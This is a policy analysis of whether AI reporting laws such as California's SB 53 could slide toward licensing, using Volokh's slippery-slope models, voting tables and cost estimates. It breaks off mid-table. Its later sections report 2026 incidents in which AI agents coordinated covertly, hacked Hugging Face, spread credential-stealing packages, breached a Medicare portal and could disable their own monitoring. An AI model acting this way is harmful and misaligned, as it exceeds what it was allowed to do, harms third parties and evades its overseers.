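A company that says it cares about safety may not want to be seen fighting a duty to publish its safety plan. This could explain why OpenAI and Google did not oppose SB 53, although they might simply have found it tolerable. Tolerance of small changes could plausibly lead to shorter deadlines, higher fees and longer forms. It is much less likely to lead to licensing, because a legislature would have to vote to make developers wait for permission, and companies would notice a change that large.

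### A changed voting agenda

A first step can also lead to a second when everyone pays attention and nobody's preferences change. In Volokh's hypothetical example about street cameras, 42% of voters want cameras with face recognition, 14% want cameras without it, and 26% want as little surveillance as possible. The other 18% think cameras are a waste of money, but that a city that has already bought them should get full use out of them. These 18% have multi-peaked preferences because they prefer both extremes to the middle option.

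Volokh assumes that any change needs 55% of the vote, to allow for obstacles such as a second chamber, a governor's signature and attachment to the status quo. A proposal to go straight to face recognition fails with 42%, but one for plain cameras passes with 56%. Once the city has bought the cameras, 18% of voters switch to supporting face recognition, which then passes with 60%. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have therefore helped to bring about face recognition, the result they liked least.

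The same thing can happen with AI laws. Imagine a legislature of 100 members who fall into three groups.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No rule | Licensing | Reporting |
| 35 | Reporting | No rule | Licensing |
| 35 | Licensing | Reporting | No rule |

If the members vote on licensing while there is no rule, it loses by 65 votes to 35. But if someone proposes reporting first, reporting beats no rule by 70 to 30, because both groups of 35 prefer it. The next vote is between licensing and reporting. The 30 members who wanted no rule dislike reporting most of all, so they join the supporters of licensing, which wins by 65 to 35.

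This is a voting cycle, because a majority would still prefer no rule to licensing, by 65 to 35. A repeal bill would therefore pass if it came to a vote, so licensing lasts only if something prevents repeal. A committee chair might refuse to schedule the bill, or a governor might veto it. Some members might also decide that abolishing a licensing office they had just paid for would be wasteful, as the reluctant camera buyers do in Volokh's example.

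The 35 members who want only reporting can prevent the slide to licensing if they anticipate it. By voting against reporting at the start, they keep their second choice, no rule, and avoid their last, licensing. Opponents of SB 53 were in effect giving moderate legislators this advice. It is good advice only if the 30 members prefer licensing to reporting. If they rank no rule first, reporting second and licensing last, reporting beats licensing by 65 to 35, so licensing does not pass.

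Licensing starts with 35 votes, so 16 of the 30 need to hold the unusual ranking for it to reach a majority of 51. To reach the 60 votes that most bills need in the US Senate, it would need 25 of them. The slide therefore requires a fairly large number of legislators who oppose a reporting law and would then vote to replace it with something much stricter.

### Who would rank reporting last?

People who make the slippery slope objection do not have this ranking, since they think licensing is worse than reporting. If a reporting law passed anyway, they would presumably vote against licensing next. So the slide becomes less likely when more opponents of reporting sincerely fear licensing.

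Companies that want legal certainty are a more plausible group. A reporting law makes a company publish promises that the state can fine it for breaking, but it does not establish whether the company's model is safe enough. A license would at least provide official approval to show customers, insurers and courts, and it might keep out smaller competitors. Such a company could reasonably prefer no rule to licensing, and licensing to reporting.

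Some evidence suggests that companies want an authority to set standards, but it doesn't establish this ranking. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023 but later changed its position. According to the law firm King & Spalding's briefing *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), leading AI companies have proposed an industry body to oversee safety standards, modeled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body could provide certainty, but companies may like the idea because the government would not be in charge. Companies would also have to persuade enough legislators to share their view.

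Some safety campaigners might also dislike the middle option, because a weak law can make the public feel safe when it isn't. But campaigners who rank licensing first would vote for it whether or not a reporting law had passed, so they can't supply the extra votes needed to move from reporting to licensing. Most of them probably don't rank reporting last either. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups called for binding government safety standards and described companies' voluntary transparency as a step forward that does not go far enough (ARI 2026). This suggests that the signatories prefer strict rules to transparency and transparency to nothing, which is the ordinary ranking.

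### The American bills from SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act

If reporting laws shift the baseline toward licensing, each new American bill should start from the last one and go further. The bills do copy one another, but the first change in the series was toward weaker rules. SB 53 required much less than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model and to be able to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits. The bill would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models.

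SB 53 left out the audits, the shutdown requirement, the prohibition and the board. New York's amendments also weakened the RAISE Act, cutting its maximum fines by 90% and leaving a text much like SB 53's. As in the water experiment, the existing rule, in this case California's law, seems to have made a stronger proposal milder.

Congress then took up the template. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, found that the draft closely followed the three state laws. In July the two representatives turned one part of the draft into a separate bill,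 the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). All five texts from SB 53 onward define a frontier model by the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

| Text | Added or tightened | Dropped or loosened |
|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Incident deadline of 72 hours instead of California's 15 days; disclosure statement; higher fines for repeat violations | Nine-tenths of its own original fines |
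| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly outside audit; disclosure statement renewed yearly instead of every two years | None of the main duties |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Government-licensed verifiers for all large developers; incidents count even if nobody is hurt | Deadline back to 15 days; no disclosure statement; deception by a model no longer an incident |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Deadline back to 72 hours; disclosure statement and deception restored; yearly audit as well as verifiers; official minimum standards for safety frameworks | Verifiers only for the very largest developers |

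The FRONTIER Act copies the Illinois act's ban on operating without a current disclosure statement almost word for word, but raises the penalty for not filing from $1,000 a day to $10,000. Its definition of a critical safety incident has the same basic structure as the one in the state laws but is stricter. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only one of the four kinds of incident in the FRONTIER Act requires actual harm, compared with three in the state laws. Theft of a model's weights, for example, would count even if it led to no injury.

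The most important additions in the FRONTIER Act concern who decides what is safe enough. Under the state laws, a company writes its own safety framework, and in Illinois an auditor checks whether the company follows it. The FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for every framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verifier, licensed by that official, to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A licensing office would have to make much the same judgment. But a developer could still release a model without waiting for the verifier's verdict. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency.

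Between September 2025 and July 2026, proposals moved from publication and incident reports to registration, audits and licensed verifiers. An opponent of SB 53 could fairly say that a slippery slope would look like this, but the sequence is weaker evidence than it seems, for several reasons.

First, compulsory audits were already in SB 1047, so the idea did not come from SB 53. Legislators wanted stronger rules before any state had a reporting law, and the later bills partly restore what Newsom vetoed. The incidents of 2026 gave legislators further reasons to want audits, which might have been just as persuasive without SB 53.

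The June draft loosened the requirements by dropping the disclosure statement and lengthening the deadline, but the July bill reversed both changes. The FRONTIER Act would let officials exempt more companies by raising the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but would not let them lower the thresholds to cover more. It would also prevent states from adding new duties. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this part of the bill is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

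Finally, the voting example involves one legislature that votes twice. New York and Illinois had no reporting laws when they passed their acts, so California's law did not change their starting point. It gave them a tested text to copy, which probably made a reporting law easier to pass. It may also have kept their legislators' attention on reporting, because they would have had to write any licensing provisions themselves.

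### Bills that go further than reporting

Some members of Congress have proposed much stronger controls without building on the state laws. In September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without complying with the developer's duties under the bill, with fines of at least $1 million a day. This clause alone does not require a model to pass a test, but it would give the government a legal power over releases that no state reporting law provides. The senators wrote the bill before any of those state laws had taken effect.

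Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026, when Sanders' office announced their bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. The announcement does not specify whether each new model would need the agency's approval after the pause, but developers would need the government to act before they could resume work. Sanders and Casar justify the bill by citing AI systems that escaped their developers' control and companies' own promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. They do not present it as an extension of reporting.

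Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, from July 2026, is easier to mistake for a licensing bill. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) says the bill would require testing of the most advanced models before deployment. As King & Spalding explain, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model at least 21 days before release and enter the model in a public registry. A new risk board would choose the tests that determine which models are covered. But the NSA could only offer guidance, and a developer could release the model after 21 days whatever the tests found.

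Warner's bill defines the models it covers by what they can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, does the same for its ban, which applies to systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Neither definition uses the 10²⁶ threshold. If the state laws were the starting point for licensing, we would expect the strictest bills to borrow from them most, but these two borrow little.

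A Senate draft from September 2026 fits the baseline argument better. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted the bill to let the government block unsafe models and to override state AI laws. AI companies have wanted such an override since SB 53. A company that dreads dealing with many different state laws might rank no rule first, a single federal system with a blocking power second, and a patchwork of state reporting duties last. This is the unusual ranking from the voting example, and the state laws would have created the reason for it.

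It is unclear whether any company would accept this trade. The three state laws are so similar that complying with all three may cost little more than complying with one, and a federal power to block a model could cost a developer far more. The safety groups that signed the ARI letter also object to exchanging strong state laws for weaker federal ones, though a bill that could stop unsafe models might satisfy them. The trade becomes more attractive to companies if other states pass conflicting laws.

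## Lower enforcement costs: what a reporting regime builds that a licensing regime could use

A reporting law can also make licensing more likely by making it cheaper to run. Volokh calls this a cost-lowering slope. It doesn't require anyone's principles to change, because any legislators who like the idea of licensing but think it too expensive may support it once the state has paid for part of it. For AI, the argument depends on how much of a licensing system a reporting office would already have built.

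### The gun registration example

Volokh's main example is a gun registry. A government that doesn't know who owns guns has no good way to enforce a ban. Searching every home would be very expensive and would anger people without guns who might otherwise have supported the ban. Relying on informers might be unpopular too. If the government does neither, many owners will probably keep their guns, and the ban may not be worthwhile. With a registry, the police need only search the homes of registered owners who don't hand in their guns. The search is even cheaper if the ban covers just one type of gun, or a region where few people own any.

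Registration could also remove a legal obstacle. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids police from searching every house in a town for guns. But if people have registered their guns and the law later bans those guns, a judge might treat the registration record as probable cause to search a registered owner's house. Volokh concedes that some judges would refuse because the owner may have lost or moved the gun, but he thinks others are at least as likely to agree.

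These are the two paths from registration to confiscation that Volokh finds fairly plausible. Confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but he says it is impossible to be sure that registration helped cause it. A later section covers what became of registries like these. Volokh also cites Pete Shields, who founded the group that became Handgun Control, Inc. In 1976, Shields described a plan to slow the production of handguns, then register them, then make almost all private possession illegal, but he did not explain how registration would help bring about the ban.

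Even if a registry makes a ban less expensive to enforce, the ban still needs public support. Volokh cites a 1999 survey in which 54% of respondents in the Northeast supported a ban on handguns for nearly everyone except the police, compared with 30% to 41% elsewhere in the country. A registry would therefore matter most where a ban is already popular and the cost of enforcing it is the main obstacle.

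The same reasoning applies to other government systems. Volokh cites law professor Peter Swire's account of Social Security numbers. The government promised that they would not become national identity numbers, but once it had paid to set up the system, it was tempted to use them for many other purposes. In 1942, the National Lawyers Guild similarly warned Congress about withholding income tax from wages, arguing that taxes that are easy to collect "tend to be extended and expanded with similar ease".

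### How large the saving has to be

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 legislators place values on licensing that are spread evenly from 0 to 160. Each one supports licensing if its value is greater than its cost:

Share in favor = (160 − remaining cost) ÷ 160

Licensing costs 100 if the state starts from nothing. Whatever a reporting law has already paid for comes off that figure.

| Already paid | Remaining cost | Share in favor |
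|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 90 | 44% |
| 20 | 80 | 50% |
| 30 | 70 | 56% |

If reporting has already covered 30 of the cost of licensing, licensing wins a majority that it would not otherwise have had. If reporting has covered only 10, licensing gains about six votes and still loses. Sharing costs produces a majority only if the two systems share more than a fifth of the cost of licensing.

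The result also depends on how the legislators' values are spread. In this example, a few legislators are always close to changing their minds. Suppose instead that 60 value licensing at 30 or less, and the other 40 value it at 130 or more. Licensing then gets 40 votes whether it costs 100 or 70. Some opponents of AI licensing would put its value below zero, because they think giving officials a veto is harmful in itself, and they would vote against it even if it cost nothing.

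In New York, the largest developers will share the full cost of running the reporting system, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A licensing office could be funded the same way, so a legislator worried only about the state budget would have little reason to object to it. But this arrangement did not originate with the reporting law. The reporting office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and more than 1,300 banks and other financial institutions. The department already gets all its funding from the companies it regulates, according to a document published by the New York State Assembly.

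### What a licensing office would inherit

Volokh suggests asking what new information, tools, experience and legal power a first step gives the government, and what each would make cheaper. A reporting law provides all four to some degree.

The most obvious piece of information is a list of developers. New York's office must publish the names of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. A gun registry is valuable because there are many guns and they are easy to hide, but the AI laws cover only a handful of companies, and officials already know who they are. A company also can't easily hide a model it sells to the public, so officials enforcing a licensing law would notice an unlicensed release without consulting a list. The list might become more useful if many more companies started training frontier models. Even then, it would name only the companies that had filed, and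 a company that hid a training run to avoid licensing would probably have avoided filing too.

The reports may be more useful than the list, because some of them concern models that outsiders cannot see. These include the summaries of risks from internal use that the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) requires. Narayan (2026) gives an example of such a model in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, an article on the legal site Lawfare. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model. The agents found a way to communicate with each other, gained access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A state that wanted to license the internal use of models would need to know that such models existed, and it couldn't learn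 this by watching what companies release. A reporting law gives the state this information, and in this respect it is closer to a gun registry.

The tools include legal definitions and standard documents. California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and companies could reuse them in a license application. CSIS finds that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share the same priorities, so other states may soon have these tools. But legislators don't need a working reporting system to get a definition, because they can copy one from a bill that never passed. They might also want a different definition, such as the capability-based one in Senator Warner's bill.

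Experience with reporting could reduce the risk that licensing would go badly. In Volokh's example, running a small school voucher program teaches officials which private schools should qualify and how to supervise them. Voters who liked vouchers but doubted that the government could manage them may support a larger program if the small one goes well, or become more doubtful if it fails. Handling AI reports competently could likewise reassure people that the state can manage licensing, but letting the reports pile up unread would add to their doubts.

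New York had little of this experience by late 2026. Its office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), about nine months after Hochul signed the original act. If a state decided to adopt licensing after an accident, already having an office could save much of that time, which could matter if public alarm were likely to fade. But the staff of a reporting office mainly learn to check whether a company has filed what it should and kept its promises. A licensing office also has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

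New York's reporting office gains legal power only over information. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the office consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident, but gives it no say over whether a company may release a model. Gun registration might make lawful a search that would otherwise have been unconstitutional. An AI report has no comparable effect, so a legislature that wanted licensing would have to create the power to refuse a release even if it already had a reporting law.

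### Sharing reports through a financial platform

Narayan's article proposes that New York use an existing financial-regulatory platform to share confidential AI safety reports securely with other states. According to its title, this would not need new legislation. New York's law already allows sharing. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a summary by an insurance publisher, the office may weigh risks to trade secrets and security when it shares reports, and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

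This could extend the cost-lowering slope beyond New York. A state with no reporting law could receive information it had not paid to collect, under an arrangement its legislators had not voted on.

An opponent of licensing would want to know what the platform was originally for, because some shared systems in finance process license applications, while others carry confidential examination files between regulators. Software designed for licensing would already have forms for applying, approving and refusing. Opponents could use this to illustrate the slippery slope, but the saving would be small. With so few companies to license, a state could handle the applications by encrypted email. Besides, Narayan proposes using the platform to share reports, which doesn't require any of the licensing functions.

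A state could also make licensing harder by choosing a reporting platform that cannot process license applications. Volokh notes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June* that the city in his street-camera example could similarly choose to buy cameras that are incompatible with face recognition. Such a platform would add little to the cost of licensing, for the same reason that a ready-made licensing platform would save little.

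### What a licensing office would still have to build

A licensing office needs one approval standard for all companies, whereas the state reporting laws let each company choose its own. The office could use the published frameworks as drafts, but the companies may set different limits, and none has to choose a limit the public would accept.

A licensing office also needs tests that predict harm, which are harder to design than they may seem. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, which Guha and colleagues discuss, students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four germs that could cause a pandemic, explained how to make them and named suppliers that might not check orders. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. The models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so this is poor evidence about current risks. But it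 shows why the office would have to measure how much a model adds to what people can already do. A test that checks only whether a model answers dangerous questions could lead the office to deny a license to a harmless model.

A model's hacking ability is easier to test than its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that a software vulnerability either exists or it doesn't, and a model either exploits it or fails to. The article describes tests for the biological risk as far more contested. A licensing office might therefore have a usable test for hacking long before it had tests for other dangers.

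Someone has to run these tests. In their essay from about 2023, Guha and colleagues wrote that no American agency was well placed or had the resources to audit AI systems. The situation has improved since then. The blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026) cites a federal figure of more than 40 evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave the center versions of their models with weaker safeguards so it could look for dangerous abilities.

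New York is also setting up a research center at Binghamton University, where about 80 scientists and researchers will work on AI safety and test powerful models, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). SUNY's announcement, *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026), lists initial funding of $30 million from a gift and $25 million from the state. The $55 million is only a loose guide to the cost of testing, since the center will also do other research. Still, the plan for 80 researchers suggests that testing models takes far more people than collecting reports. The New York office preparing to collect reports had just hired its first full-time employee.

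A licensing system would also need a way to hear appeals and to stop companies from releasing models without approval. New York's reporting law provides for a hearing before the office can fine a company for failing to file. A dispute over whether a model is too dangerous to release would be much longer and more technical, and a lot of money could depend on it.

The largest burden of licensing may be delay, which a reporting law does nothing to reduce. Just Security reports that in May 2026 President Trump withdrew a draft order on government review of models over concerns that it could slow American companies in their competition with China. That review was voluntary, and a compulsory one would presumably raise the same concern more strongly.

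The table gives rough guesses at the share of licensing's cost that a reporting system would cover. As in the voting example, the whole cost is set at 100.

| What licensing requires | Assumed cost | What reporting provides | Assumed saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding developers and collecting fees | 2 | Almost all of it | 2 |
| Definitions and standard documents | 3 | Most, if licensing covers the same models | 2 |
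| Secure channels and records | 3 | Most | 2 |
| General staff | 7 | A small core | 2 |
| Approval standards | 10 | Company frameworks to work from | 1 |
| Tests and evaluators | 25 | None | 0 |
| Appeals and enforcement of refusals | 10 | Almost none | 0 |
| Delayed or refused releases | 40 | None | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **9** |

With a saving of 9, support for licensing rises from 37.5% to about 43%. Even if the saving were twice as large, support would reach only 49%. Some legislators might ignore the cost of delay and count only the other items, which add up to 60. Reporting would then cover 15% of the cost they cared about. If every legislator reasoned this way, licensing would already have a majority without a reporting law, at 62.5%, and reporting would raise its support to 68%.

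Someone who thinks staff and records make up a much larger share of the cost could conclude that reporting would create a majority for licensing. The estimate would also change if the licensing law required a developer only to submit its existing framework and wait for an official to sign it. The state would then need few tests or evaluators, and a reporting office could do most of the work. Such a license would provide little assurance that a model was safe, but it would still let officials hold up a release. The cost-lowering argument therefore applies more strongly to a cheap, superficial licensing system than to one that tests models carefully.

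### Tools that governments would build anyway

Governments are already paying for the tests and evaluators that licensing would need, but not because of reporting laws. CAISI had completed its 40 evaluations by May 2026, although Congress had not passed a reporting law, and a private gift provided more than half the initial money for New York's center. In June, the federal government ordered a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, which Just Security describes as "scaffolding" for a compulsory system. The next month, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models, like the body that supervises American stockbrokers.

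These programs may make licensing cheaper, but they would do so even if every reporting bill had failed, so they don't count toward the slope effect.

Government testing programs could still make the small saving from reporting more important. Suppose they cover 15 of the 100 units of cost. Without a reporting law, the remaining cost is 85 and licensing gets 47% support. With one, the cost falls by another 9, to 76, and support rises to 52.5%. Reporting then produces a majority, although it covers less than a tenth of the system's cost.

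A reporting law changes the outcome only if testing programs save more than 11 units but no more than 20. Licensing fails even with the law if they save less than that, and passes without it if they save more. Under the costs assumed above, that range means other programs have paid for roughly half to four-fifths of the tests and evaluators that licensing needs. Governments may be closer to that range for hacking than for biological weapons, so a reporting law would be most likely to win a majority for a license limited to hacking risks.

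## Failed and alarming reports: pressure for audits and approval

A reporting law can also lead to stronger rules if it works badly. If companies file late, empty or false reports, legislators who never cared much about the reports may still object to companies ignoring the law. Volokh calls this an enforcement-need slope. It differs from the case where the reports are honest and frightening, and legislators act on what they learn.

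### People who dislike a flouted law more than no law

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* illustrates the idea with a hypothetical vote on whether to keep marijuana legal. Voters can keep it legal, ban it with light enforcement, or ban it with harsh enforcement, including intrusive searches and strict penalties. A fifth of them would most like to keep it legal, but if it is banned, they want the ban strictly enforced because they think a law people openly ignore leads to contempt for all laws. Volokh's real-life example is William Howard Taft, who opposed Prohibition because he thought it would be nearly impossible to enforce. After it passed, he was willing to uphold harsh enforcement measures, including wiretaps without a warrant.

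Any change needs 55% of the vote. A strict ban on marijuana gets 50% at first and fails, but a lightly enforced ban gets 60% and passes. Strict enforcement is then put to a vote. Compared with the first vote, it loses the 10% of voters who prefer a strict ban to no ban but a mild ban to a strict one, and gains the 20% who can't stand seeing a law ignored, so it passes with 60%. A proposal to make marijuana legal again would then get only 50% and fail.

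In the AI case, these swing voters would be legislators who think a reporting law is needless paperwork, but think it is worse for a company to lie to the state and get away with it. A legislator could easily hold this view without wanting any regulation of AI. Volokh adds that people admire persistence and resent lawbreakers who go unpunished, and that politicians would rather tighten a failing law than admit it was a mistake.

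However, this slope leads more naturally to audits than to licensing. Strict enforcement of a reporting duty, like strict enforcement of a marijuana ban, keeps the same rule and adds ways to enforce it, such as larger fines, inspectors, or an outside auditor who checks the reports. A license doesn't make reports accurate, since a licensed company can still file a false one. Legislators would probably turn to licensing for this reason only if they decided that checking the reports had failed too.

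### Learning from honest reports

Now suppose the reports are complete and honest, and they show developers losing control of their models. If legislators read them and adopt licensing, the reporting law has made licensing more likely, which counts toward the slope effect, but nobody has broken the law. One way to tell learning from an enforcement-need slope is to ask whether legislators would have voted the same way after reading the same facts in a newspaper. If so, they were responding to the danger rather than to the need for enforcement, which would be their reason if their votes depended on a company having broken the reporting law.

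The stated purpose of SB 53 is learning. In their Carnegie paper, Ziosi and others describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. They present the law as a way to produce the evidence that governments lack.

Opponents of licensing who object to reporting because legislators might learn from it arguably want those legislators to stay ignorant in case they make a reasonable decision. Honest reports can also reassure people. Imagine legislators who think there is a 20% chance that AI models are dangerous enough to justify licensing, and who will adopt it only if their estimate rises above 50%. Without reports, they don't adopt licensing. Now suppose a reporting law would produce alarming reports 90% of the time if the models are dangerous and 10% of the time if they are safe.

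| | Alarming reports | Quiet reports |
|---|---|---|
| Models are dangerous (20%) | 18% | 2% |
| Models are safe (80%) | 8% | 72% |
| **Total** | **26%** | **74%** |
| **Chance of danger, given the reports** | **69%** | **3%** |

Alarming reports lead these legislators to adopt licensing, so the slope effect is 26 percentage points. The models really are dangerous in 18 of those points, and the other 8 are false alarms. If licensing does 50 units of good when the danger is real and 50 units of harm when it isn't, the reporting law produces an expected gain of 5 units, despite its large slope effect.

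The effect reverses if the legislators start out more worried. If their initial estimate is 60%, they would adopt licensing even without reports. With a reporting law, they would get quiet reports 42% of the time, which would lower their estimate to about 14% and persuade them not to adopt licensing. Reporting would therefore reduce the chance of licensing from 100% to 58%.

Real legislators may not weigh evidence this carefully. Incident reports leave out what the models did well, and one vivid incident may influence people more than a hundred uneventful months. Suppose that, in the first example, safe models produced alarming reports 40% of the time instead of 10%. An alarming report would then raise the chance of danger to only 36%, and a careful legislator would not act on it. If legislators adopted licensing anyway, the expected gain of 5 would become an expected loss of 7. Even an accurate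 report of a danger doesn't show that licensing would reduce it.

An opponent can therefore fairly count the mistakes that reports would lead legislators to make as an argument against reporting duties. It is harder to justify counting the cases in which legislators correctly recognize a danger and choose a remedy that works. Some people think licensing would do harm however dangerous the models were, perhaps because officials would judge the models badly. They can consistently count all 26 points against reporting duties, but they then need to explain why even well-informed legislators would be wrong to adopt licensing.

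### What brought the facts out in 2026

Reporting duties brought out few of the many alarming facts about AI models that emerged in 2026. Hugging Face itself announced on July 16 that an AI agent had hacked it, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the hack against the four kinds of incident in the state laws. Three require serious harm, which had not occurred. The fourth, deception by a model, counts only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was the hardest to meet, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. A deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the SB 53 reports, also told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold",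 according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

OpenAI reported the hack to the European Commission's AI Office, but it is unclear whether the law required this. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Hacking a company seems to fit only if it harms "property", which LawAI thinks refers to physical objects. The Commission's guidelines, which don't bind companies or courts, add serious cybersecurity breaches. The act may also not cover a model never put on the European market. The model mainly responsible for the hack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release,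 though a second model involved had gone on sale on July 9.

Other incidents reached regulators late or not at all. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI says OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. According to Mission Local, the public learned from Reuters that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website that month. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government found out only in September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the breach. Neither the AI Act nor the American state laws would have required it to tell Australia.

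Outside investigators revealed some of the details, but only because companies gave them access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another research group, published a report on the Hugging Face hack in late August. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited their investigation to events from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

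The publication duty did play a part in one dispute. In February, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework promised, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. It replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The Midas Project could make the accusation because it could compare the framework with the model's safety report, both of which SB 53 requires. Leading developers were already publishing similar documents, so the law mainly added penalties for breaking the promises in them.

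It is hard to know how well companies have complied with the rest of the law. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public sees only a yearly summary of the incident reports. A company can also file very little without breaking the law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for what companies disclose about their risk management, and LawAI points out that a developer that assesses its internal risks less thoroughly has less to report. This lack of information weakens the enforcement-need slope, because voters can't resent violations they don't know about.

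California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on November 16, but apparently not for failing to report it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes claims that the company was a public nuisance and made deceptive promises about safety. Attorney General Rob Bonta had already subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta also used OpenAI's own publications against it, including its disclosure that agents inside the company could disable their monitoring. Other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a mostly voluntary system, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. A reporting duty would reduce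 this disadvantage by requiring both groups to report.

### Where the pressure went

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, with fines of up to $20 million a day. Possible triggers include a model evading shutdown orders, or conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Lieu cited the hack as a reason for the bill. But two days is very little time to write a bill, so the sponsors probably already had the idea and used the hack as an occasion to present it.

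In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. This resembles the change of position in Volokh's example, except that OpenAI was responding to its own models' behavior rather than complaining that others were flouting the law. It may also have had commercial reasons. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the head of an AI company who argued that the extra costs could create a "moat" against smaller competitors.

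Governor Newsom then ordered state agencies to recommend new rules, including some from the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The recommendations appeared in November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, called them a starting point (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*).

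| Proposal | Reporting and monitoring | Outside checks | Shutdown | Permission before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Incident reports | None described | By federal order | None described |
| OpenAI's request, August | Monitoring for serious incidents during development | None described | None described | None described |
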